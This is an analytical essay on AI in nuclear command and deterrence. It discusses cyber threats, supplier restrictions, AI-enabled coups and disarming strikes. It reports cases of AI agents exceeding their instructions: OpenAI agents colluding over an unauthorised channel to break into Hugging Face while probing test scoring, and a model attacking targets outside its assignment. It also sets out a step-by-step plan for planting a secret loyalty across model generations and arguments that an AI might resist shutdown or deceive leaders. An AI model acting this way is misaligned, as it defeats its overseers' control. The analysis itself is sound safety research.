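An attacker who finds a flaw still has much to do before controlling a weapon, and Lindsay thinks defenders may have the advantage when the target is complex and valuable, because its owner has the resources to monitor the network closely and run counterintelligence against people who might help an intruder. He wrote in 2019, before AI could do any of this work, but the advantage he describes depends on monitoring, and Astra's flat score for evasion suggests that monitoring still works. It would stop working if models improved at evading detection as quickly as they have improved at breaking in.

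Governments are the most important attackers here, and they don't need to wait for a company to sell them a model. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports an NCSC warning that China is probably the best placed to use AI against British infrastructure and other strategic targets, and that Russia keeps trying to penetrate British military networks. Both governments have denied such accusations. The warning did not specifically mention nuclear command.

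Less capable groups may follow soon. By AISI's measurements, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision, are four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Safeguards on closed models delay misuse but do not rule it out. AISI found a way past all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of work, though OpenAI then updated them. A small group with such a model would be unlikely to reach a launch system. It could more easily interfere with the civilian networks and news reports that leaders also rely on in a crisis, and even a crude deception there might do harm. AI agents have also broken into outside systems that nobody told them to attack, so an intrusion could happen without a human planning it.

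Defence may become more automatic in response. The NCSC has proposed a "Cyber Shield", in which some AI agents would look for weaknesses and others would block attacks as they happened. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the idea because people cannot keep up with attacks that run at machine speed. He adds that in critical systems the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. A nuclear command network is an extreme case, because a defensive agent could mistake a genuine launch order for an intrusion and cut the link that carried it. The result would be denial, and an enemy who knew what triggered the agent could try to cause this mistake.

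## Could control be lost to a supplier, a faction or the AI itself?

Defences against hackers keep out people who lack permission to access the system. A supplier, a senior official and an AI installed by the owner already have that permission, so each could in principle capture the software without breaking in. Their possible actions range from withholding a useful tool to shaping a President's choices. Most of the evidence comes from outside nuclear command.

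### When the supplier says no

By March 2026 US forces were using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in their campaign against Iran. Manson and Eastland report in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk* that until recently Claude had been the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. It also ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps the military find targets.

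Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", and when the talks failed it declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a judge in San Francisco struck down one version of the label in August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another version, based on a different law. The majority accepted the Defense Secretary's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail.

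The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what power a supplier's conditions give it. KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes a Pentagon statement that no vendor may "insert itself into the chain of command". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that his exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. That fairly describes a contract clause, which a government can renegotiate or, at worst, ignore. It fits less well if the supplier has trained the restriction into the model, because then the refusal comes in the middle of the work and no officer can overrule it. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who ran the negotiations, objected to preferences "baked into the model".

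None of this concerned nuclear weapons, and the court was discussing a possible shutdown, not one that had occurred. If a supplier did have this kind of power over a nuclear force, it could deny help to the force's planners, for example through a model that refuses to work on a war plan, but that would not enable the supplier to fire any weapons.

How much control an owner loses with a supplier depends on how long the owner must manage without the software. The Pentagon allowed six months to replace Claude, and Michael remarked that this was not like deleting Outlook from a desktop. A six-month gap is tolerable for a planning aid in peacetime, but not for a program that sorts missile warnings, where even six minutes could matter. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not rely on any single supplier of language models.

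Anthropic's restrictions were at least public. A buyer has more to fear from restrictions or functions that it does not know about, and Pakistan refused American locks for its warheads out of the same fear. American law defines supply-chain risk mainly as the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system or secretly add something to it. Since nobody can check a trained model by reading its code, the buyer mostly has to test its behaviour, and tests are a poor way of finding something that its maker wants to hide. If a hidden function responds only to one particular sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about 300 years to try them all. Examining the training data or the inside of the model may be quicker, but the supplier has to allow it.

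The supplier may also be unaware that its software has been tampered with. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) point out that many defence contractors have weak security themselves. Their example is the SolarWinds hack of 2020, in which intruders reached government networks by tampering with a trusted company's software.

### Secret loyalties

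In the Anthropic dispute, a company disagreed openly with its government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a very small group, or even one person, could quietly use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy.

Their argument starts from the fact that rulers need other people. A would-be dictator has to persuade soldiers to shoot and officials to carry on working, and any of them might refuse. AI that could do those jobs would remove this obstacle. The systems might be openly loyal to one leader, or they might have what Davidson and colleagues call a secret loyalty, in which they appear to serve the law and the public while working for somebody else. The main suspects are the heads of AI companies, because they control how the systems are made. The plan would go roughly like this:

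1. A company replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that obey its chief executive.
2. The chief executive tells those systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models.
3. Each generation helps to design the one after it and passes the allegiance on.
4. The armed forces buy a descendant of these models, test it, find nothing wrong and put it in charge of robots or weapons.
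5. The systems follow orders until there is an opportunity to seize power, and then act for the person they secretly serve.

Some evidence supports the second step. Davidson and colleagues cite experiments with "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. The experimenters planted that behaviour, which makes it plausible that somebody could plant a loyalty. The experiments provide less evidence about whether such a loyalty would survive several generations of retraining.

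The rest of the plan depends on conditions that did not exist when Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025. AI would have to surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking, and armed forces would have to let it replace people. The company would also need to be well ahead of whoever was checking its work. A long chain of models gives the plotters many chances to fail. If each generation had a 10 percent chance of losing the loyalty and a separate 10 percent chance of exposing it, the plot would survive five generations about 35 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but a 35 percent chance would alarm a state even though it would discourage a plotter, so the argument deserves attention even from someone who doubts each step.

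### What nuclear custody rules would do

Staging a coup is a different task from capturing a nuclear arsenal. Coup leaders need forces that can hold buildings and keep the rest of the army away, and Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough. Nuclear weapons are almost useless for this because they cannot be used to occupy buildings.

A faction that succeeded would probably get the arsenal anyway, through the presidency. If its leader became President, or controlled the President, the faction would also control the codes. The custody rules would then work in the usurper's favour, because authentication checks only whether an order comes from the person who holds the card, not whether that person came to power lawfully. The remaining obstacle would be the officers who had to decide whom to recognise as President.

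The rules would do much better against a disloyal model at a lower level. A program that helps with planning or maintenance does not have the launch codes and cannot enter the pattern of pulses that signals human intent to the warhead. It would also have to get past crews who work in pairs under the two-person rule, which is designed for situations like this, where one participant may be a traitor and nobody knows which.

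That protection would mostly disappear if AI systems took over the custodians' jobs. If one officer in a thousand would misuse a weapon, and two officers with unrelated loyalties must agree to use it, the chance that both would misuse it is one in a million. But if both posts were filled by copies of a single model with a one in a thousand chance of being secretly loyal to somebody, the chance that both were disloyal would still be one in a thousand, because the copies would share the same loyalty. Screening would also be harder, because governments judge people partly by years of conduct and a new model has no such record.

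AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader may be a more immediate danger to a nuclear force than systems with secret loyalties. The people who carry out a President's launch order have no veto, but they can hesitate, ask questions or refuse an order they believe is illegal. A government that replaced them with systems loyal to the President would remove this informal check, and it could do so openly by presenting the change as a gain in speed and reliability.

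### Why an AI might value control of weapons

An AI system might also act against its owner without any human conspirator. The usual argument is that a system can achieve almost any long-term goal more easily if it has plenty of resources and nobody can switch it off. A capable AI might therefore try to avoid shutdown and gain resources even though nobody gave it a desire for power. Weapons could help with both, because people who fear retaliation are less likely to interfere. Turchin and Denkenberger applied this reasoning to military AI in 2018.

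*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build AI far more intelligent than people. Two of them, losing the race and starting a war, are familiar from earlier arms races. The third is loss of control, in which both countries cut corners on safety and the winner gets a system that it can't control.

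The argument shows that weapons could be useful to such a system, but not that they would be its best option, and nuclear weapons look like a particularly poor one. An AI runs on data centres that need electricity, spare parts and people to maintain them, and a nuclear war would destroy much of this. Firing the missiles would usually defeat the AI's purpose, unless it could achieve its goal without surviving. Threatening to fire them would reveal the capture and give the owner a chance to undo it. Copying itself to other computers, earning money or persuading people to help would attract less attention.

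The same reasoning makes denial more attractive. People might use weapons against an AI's data centres, and a war between countries might destroy them by accident, so an AI that wanted to survive could benefit from making sure that nobody's missiles worked. It could also benefit from deceiving leaders about what it was doing. But it is a large assumption that an AI would be sensible about its own survival when, by hypothesis, its makers got its goals wrong.

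Whatever its goals, an AI can only use the access it has or can get. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, focus on three things that an AI system's owners can control, rather than on what the system is inclined to do, which nobody understands well: the deployment context (the task and its surroundings), the affordances (the tools and connections available to the system) and the permissions (what it may do with them). A model that summarises satellite reports has few affordances. It would have many more if it could also reroute messages on a command network, as defensive agents of the kind DARPA is developing might have to.

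Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen this access over time, until some systems could cause a disaster if anything went wrong. They also warn that an advanced AI might persuade poorly informed users to grant it more access. They think either bad goals or an ordinary malfunction could trigger a disaster. The point about malfunctions is more useful for a nuclear force, because it applies even if the force's owner doubts that AI will ever have goals of its own. They give no figures for the risk, but argue that society will very probably face a threat of lost control eventually.

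### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than steal the answers.

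This lends some support to the argument about useful means. The agents had no evident ambition beyond the test, but they took over someone else's systems because doing so helped with it. An AI might misuse a military network for an equally small reason.

AISI found something similar in a simulation. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that an early version of GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, by compromising software those targets relied on. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3 percent of runs. AISI counted completed attacks, and Astra is much better at hacking, so the increase may reflect greater skill rather than a greater inclination to disobey.

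Both cases provide little evidence about whether an AI could take over nuclear weapons. Hugging Face is a company on the public internet, and the agents that attacked it already had a hacking task and the tools to carry it out. In the AISI test, nothing real was at risk, and OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber activity were off. No agent in either case had to obtain a launch code, persuade a crew or cross into a physically separate network. The percentages also don't show how often a model would exceed its instructions while summarising intelligence or ordering spare parts.

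A designer might have one AI agent propose a change to a command network and another approve it, and count them as independent safeguards. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face case in July were also supposed to be independent, but they found a way to communicate and then worked together. About 500 did not join the attack, so agents of the same kind do not always act alike. It would still be unwise to rely on the second agent to act independently of the first.

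### A human decides, but from what?

AI is most likely to influence a nuclear decision by giving advice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use the weapons. The count is generous because it includes Russia, which has not made the same kind of political commitment as the other long-established nuclear powers. In any case, these promises cover the decision itself but largely leave open who or what prepares the assessment and the list of options for the person deciding.

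That person may rely too heavily on the machine, a problem called automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had an automated aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. Those with the aid tended to miss events that it did not flag. They also followed its advice when it was wrong, even though reliable instruments contradicted it. In a warning centre, the first error would mean overlooking an attack, or a sign of a false alarm, because the screen did not highlight it. The second would mean accepting a false warning despite a radar operator's doubts.

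By contrast, when Wehsener and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise (a discussion-based war game) about AI in nuclear command, players discounted information from AI tools and had more confidence in human advisers. They published this in February 2023, when few officials had used a modern language model, and they could not tell whether unfamiliarity was the reason. Three years later, people familiar with the Iran campaign told Manson and Eastland that Claude had become central to it. Such heavy use suggests that the distrust of 2023 may not last, though it does not show that users trust AI blindly.

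Distrusting an AI carries its own risks and gives leaders only partial protection. An intruder who corrupts some of an AI's data, and makes this known, can lead commanders to doubt all of its output. Wehsener and colleagues warn that this could paralyse a decision. A sceptical leader can also reject a recommendation to attack, but cannot choose a sensible alternative that the program left out and no adviser proposed.

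### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If language models may shape the options, it matters what they tend to recommend. In the best-known experiment, described in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

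At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. AI Frontiers cites this figure, which is easily misread as the share of decisions. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. Most of the nuclear use was "tactical", meaning limited strikes rather than an attack on the other country's cities and main forces.

| Model | Games in which it used nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened all-out nuclear attack or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
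|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. Payne's game includes random accidents that replace a player's choice with a more extreme one, and these accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war, and it did so once.

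GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 percent of the others. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne cannot be sure that time pressure caused the difference. If it did, a model that seemed cautious in unhurried testing could give very different advice to a President with ten minutes to decide. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved making a concession.

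There are good reasons not to treat these results as a forecast. The rules reward escalation, because the side that takes the more extreme action each turn generally gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. The instructions describe one of the leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and some scenarios warn that an opportunity may not come again. A model that escalates under those conditions may simply be playing well. Payne answers that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions, so the instructions cannot have dictated the results. This is a good defense against the charge that he scripted the outcome, but all three could still be far more warlike in his game than elsewhere. No people played the same game for comparison, and Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models will soon replace the ones he tested.

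Jensen and colleagues, from the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used a simpler method on a much larger scale. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country that receives the advice and adding sentences about the danger. They collected 380,560 responses by putting each question five times to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.

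In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and use together ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM.

Part of the gap between 2 percent and 95 percent arises because each game contains many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn, so a typical game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one. A chance of about 9 percent per decision would raise that to 95 percent. Decisions in a game are not independent, since one strike tends to provoke another, but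 the calculation shows that a model does not have to recommend nuclear weapons very often to use them in most long crises, and real crises also involve many decisions.

The benchmark has different weaknesses as a forecast. A multiple-choice question does not let the adviser ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message. When Jensen and colleagues reran some questions with "none of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it 19 percent of the time in the escalation scenarios, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The benchmark also has no correct answers to score against and no human answers for comparison. An earlier study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues in 2024, did compare models with humans, but its war game between the United States and China had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, it found that models can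 be more aggressive than national-security experts and that the models' choices shift when the scenario changes.

They found many such shifts themselves. Averaged over all the models, the share of nuclear threats and use was 31 percent when the advice was for North Korea and 10 percent when it was for the United States. The difference may be partly reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Telling the model that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the share significantly for three models, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. Someone who controlled the wording of the question could therefore influence some models a little without altering the software.

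Asking the same question again could matter more. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others, although only chance and the order of the options differed between runs. A staff officer who wanted a particular recommendation could keep asking until the model produced it, then bring the President that answer.

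## Could superiority in software take the place of a nuclear arsenal?

A government far ahead of its rivals in AI might hope for more than access to one network or influence over one adviser. It might hope for software dominance, a lead in AI and cyber capability large enough to override or disable a rival's military systems at will. A country with that lead might seem to have no need of nuclear weapons and no reason to fear anyone else's. Software could take the place of an arsenal in three senses, and it would have to do different things in each.

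### Disarming, coercing, deterring

The most ambitious aim is to deny a rival the use of its entire arsenal. The denial has to last until the attacker has won the war or destroyed the weapons by other means. Success would remove the danger of nuclear retaliation, but it would not give the attacker any new destructive power. A country without nuclear weapons that disabled Russia's would still have to face the Russian army.

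A state could instead use secret access to a rival's command system to coerce that rival. The access would have to last for years, the state would have to be able to prove to the rival that the access is real, and the rival would have to be unable to remove it after hearing the threat.

A country with superior software could deter attack without disabling other countries' arsenals, by threatening to use AI and cyber weapons to wreck an attacker's power grid, banks and communications. For these weapons to replace a nuclear arsenal, the damage would have to be nearly as certain and as unacceptable as that of a nuclear strike, and the weapons would have to survive whatever the enemy did first.

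### The wonder weapon

Most of the debate is about disarming a rival, because nuclear weapons limit what even a much stronger country can demand. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the question on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage on matters Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war. If AI removed that risk, the stronger country could demand much more.

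Some researchers think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work, might produce a weapon that could take the place of a nuclear arsenal. Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, warned the US Senate in March 2025 of "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". His example was an AI so good at finding weaknesses that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike" (Washington Times, 2025). Nuclear strategists call a completely successful disarming strike a "splendid first strike". Mitre's version would prevent the victim from retaliating with cyberattacks, but the victim's missiles would still work.

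*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country with sole possession of superintelligence, or AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might be as overwhelming to its rivals as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The paper distinguishes two levels of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its enemies without disturbing nuclear deterrence, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" has also overturned the nuclear balance and has its rivals at its mercy.

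They put an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure at the lower level, because the country would keep its nuclear deterrent. Most of their examples for the higher level are physical, such as finding every submarine and mobile launcher or building a complete missile defence. They also mention elaborate deceptions that could hide an attacker's intentions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds fast autonomous weapons, such as small drones, that might knock out command posts and nuclear weapons. These works give much more support to the idea that an AI lead could defeat an arsenal than to the idea that hacking alone could.

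Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that superintelligence would speed up all military research, so the decisive weapon may be one that nobody has thought of yet. No one can rule that out, but an unknown weapon, like a known one, would have to leave almost none of the other side's nuclear arsenal intact. Unlike the Aztecs, who could not strike Spain after their defeat, a country with surviving nuclear weapons could still destroy its attacker's cities.

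### The price of a disarming strike

A more detailed argument, which does not depend on superintelligence, comes from Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, lists six things that an attacker has to do at once:

- stop the victim from launching its missiles on warning, before the attack arrives
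- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its missile silos
- shoot down any missiles that survive
- overcome the reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all

Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physics, has kept these out of reach. In his example, an enemy can add a missile for $1 million, but the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so missile defence isn't worth the money. If AI cut the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000, and the enemy's costs stayed the same, building interceptors would make sense. But Pimpale forecasts that in the mid-2030s AI could cut military costs tenfold, which in this example would only make an interceptor cost the same as a missile.

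Even a tenfold cost reduction is hard to justify from the company accounts Pimpale cites. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development took 28 to 48 percent of spending, and overheads such as finance, legal work and sales took another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by between half and 70 percent. For a tenfold reduction, the companies would also have to save 70 to 80 percent on everything else, including materials, technicians and launches. Pimpale expects parts to get much cheaper. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Such savings could be large, but a saving on one component does not show that a whole missile defence would become similarly cheaper.

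Cyberattack plays only a supporting role in this plan. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but he expects AI to find flaws that an attacker could use to confuse or delay it. His longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, explains why a delay might be enough. If leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a launch, and the fastest missiles arrive in under ten, a few more minutes of confusion would give the attacker time to destroy more silos.

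The plan also requires a nuclear arsenal, so a state that had given up its nuclear weapons in favour of software could not carry it out. Pimpale draws on a 2006 scenario by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in which the United States needed 2,890 warheads to hit 799 Russian targets. He expects more accurate missiles to reduce the number of warheads and the size of their explosions, but the warheads would still be nuclear. AI would make the attacker's own nuclear weapons more effective.

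### Why software alone would probably leave survivors

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten a nuclear command system, and also the hardest to assess. He gives three reasons to doubt that it could disarm a rival. States are likely to protect these networks better than almost any others, and to spread them over several systems with different software. The attacker would probably need continuous access beforehand, and an intrusion that the owner discovered might look like the start of a nuclear attack. Finally, the attacker cannot safely test its malware on the real target, so it has to practise on a model.

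The testing problem is the hardest to overcome. A better AI could build a better model of the arsenal's systems and help spies gather information for it, but the model might still leave out a part that a technician replaced last month.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubts that an early superintelligence could easily neutralise an arsenal before its owner noticed and acted. Delaney points out that states can thoroughly isolate their command systems from outside networks, although Pimpale notes that Stuxnet got past such isolation. Physical methods, such as tiny drones that damage launchers, would also be unlikely to succeed completely and could leave dozens of warheads ready for use. Yet Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States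 had superintelligence, so an arsenal that probably still works may not reassure its owner very much.

The owner can also change the launch arrangements. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a government afraid of decapitation could give more people the authority to launch, or build a dead hand that fires unless it receives a coded message at regular intervals. An attacker who cut communications to such a system would cause the retaliation it wanted to prevent. In their most extreme example, a weaker state threatens to detonate a hidden stockpile in a remote place and perhaps bring on a nuclear winter. Missile defence could not prevent this, because no missile would be launched.

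Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous, and one reason to agree is that automated retaliation systems could be captured. Still, an attacker must consider that a rival may have secretly adopted one of these measures. Britain already has letters of last resort, so a submarine captain who hears nothing from London may still retaliate.

### Four missiles out of four hundred

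A complete disarming attack is demanding because it must disable every missile. Suppose a country has 400 missiles, and an attacker's software has a 99 percent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. On average, four missiles would survive. The chance that none would survive is 0.99^400, or about 1.8 percent.

| Chance of disabling each missile | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
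|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 0.999 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.9999 | 0.04 | 96% |

To be 95 percent sure of disabling every missile, the attacker would need to fail no more than about once in 7,800 attempts. Complicated equipment is rarely that reliable, even when its owner maintains it.

A flaw shared by all 400 missiles removes this protection. An attack that exploits the flaw and works 99 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of leaving no missiles. The average number of survivors is still four, because all 400 missiles survive in the remaining 1 percent of cases. An official who looked only at the average could therefore mistake an arsenal that almost certainly does not deter for one that almost certainly does.

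The owner's best protection is to use a variety of launch systems. Suppose the attacker has an 80 percent chance of defeating any particular system. If all 400 missiles use the same one, the attacker has the same chance of disarming the whole force. If the owner divides them among ten unrelated systems, the chance falls to 11 percent. But ten systems would be expensive to build and maintain, and they could share weaknesses if they had a supplier in common.

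Whether an 80 percent chance would tempt anyone depends on what the attacker could gain and lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the point at which a nuclear first strike breaks even:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here V is the value of success, π is the chance of eliminating the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage if the attempt fails, and I is the cost of making the attempt. If I is small enough to ignore, an attacker with a 1.8 percent chance of success needs V to be about 55 times D. The required value falls to a quarter of D at 80 percent and about a hundredth of D at 99 percent.

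A shared flaw therefore looks very tempting to exploit under the formula. But a quarter of the damage from a nuclear war is still enormous, and the attacker would have only an estimate of π, based on software untested on the real missiles. On the other hand, the formula assumes that a state that waits stays safe, so it understates the temptation for a government that expects an attack anyway.

The formula also counts four surviving missiles as the same disaster as 400. Strategists disagree about whether it should. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant view among academics is that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. By that reasoning, a software attack could be worth making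 even if it was sure to miss some missiles.

Missile defence might then intercept the surviving missiles. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If four missiles survived, with one warhead each, the United States could fire 11 interceptors at each warhead and would have a better than 99.9 percent chance of stopping all four. This assumes that the interceptors fail independently and that the enemy uses no decoys. A surviving submarine would be a much bigger problem because it could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Against 200 warheads, the 44 interceptors would stop about 24, and about 176 would get through.

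A government that could disarm a rival might choose not to. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, and Winter-Levy notes that it did not use this advantage to attack. Pimpale answers that a state might not have to attack, because a rival that saw no chance of surviving a nuclear war might give in once the state made its superiority public. But a public threat gives the rival time to prepare, and the rival may doubt the threat, as it would doubt any claim about an untested weapon.

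### Which side can adapt faster?

Much of the disagreement is about timing. If AI gives one state a military advantage faster than its rivals can respond, their arsenals may be vulnerable for a while, even if the rivals could eventually protect them. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead would take two to five years to build what it needed for a disarming strike. He thinks it could also answer countermeasures faster than its rivals could develop them.

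Nuclear forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the American Columbia-class submarine. Construction of the first one began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is to serve until late in the century. If AI sped up research enough, an attacker could find new weaknesses during that time faster than anyone could redesign the submarines. There may also be no credible repair for some of the weaknesses that AI might find in present systems. This argument is probably the best reply to the claim that an owner can always adapt.

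The political scientist James Fearon thinks AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability, according to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Rendall and colleagues give the reason: countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines or stop missiles, and even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. They add that other analysts expect spies to steal any AI breakthrough before it gives one country a lasting advantage.

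*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but too uncertain to justify the risk. An arsenal would therefore give its owner time, and the value of that time would depend on whether the owner had advanced AI of its own. China has advanced AI, so it could probably protect its ability to retaliate. Russia has many weapons but hardly any AI industry, and might become economically obsolete while its missiles still worked. The smaller nuclear powers would be the most vulnerable, because they have fewer warheads and less varied forces.

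Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress could change their conclusion. If AI went from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months, rivals might not have time to respond. They might not even realize they needed to, because a state could build nothing visible and still greatly improve its analysis of the satellite pictures it already collects. Winter-Levy still expects armed forces to move more slowly than the technology, since they would have to test it, change their plans and rehearse an attack that left no room for error.

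### Finding submarines and trucks

AI could also threaten an arsenal by locating the weapons for missiles or other forces to destroy. Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar that detects their wakes. In his shorter article, Pimpale also describes satellites that measure depth with pulses of light, and underwater drones that would follow each submarine once the satellites had found it.

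Pimpale admits that no single method of detecting submarines would be decisive and that several have hard physical limits. He estimates that a combination could make the oceans sufficiently transparent within two to four years if AI could speed up manufacturing as well as design. Tom Stefanick, whose 2025 study both Pimpale and Winter-Levy cite, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. The submarines' owners can jam sensors or create decoys by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Pimpale replies that a forecast of general technical progress may not account for a large AI lead, which could put one side many years ahead of the other.

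A temporary advantage has some precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. The Soviet Union then kept them closer to home and made them quieter. By 2018 a retired American naval intelligence officer doubted that the United States could reliably find Chinese submarines in a crisis.

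AI is better suited to finding missiles on trucks, because states have many satellite pictures to search and good photographs to train a program on, including some from military parades in Beijing. But a state can hide its missiles with netting, decoys and movement at night, none of which needs advanced technology. In peacetime many of the trucks are in their garrisons, so tracking them matters most once a crisis has begun.

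One great advantage of tracking over a software attack is that the attacker can check it in peacetime. A navy that thinks it has followed a submarine for two months can see whether the submarine returns to port when expected. But a new fleet of satellites or underwater sensors is hard to hide, which gives the other side time to prepare. The attacker must still destroy the weapons it finds, and in most published models of a strike on truck-mounted missiles, it does so by bombarding the area around each truck with nuclear warheads.

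Cyberattacks and physical strikes would work best together. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack might delay the victim's response long enough for the attacker to find and destroy more submarines and launchers. The software would then not have to keep anything disabled for long, but the attacker would still need weapons that could destroy those forces.

### Secret access as a means of coercion

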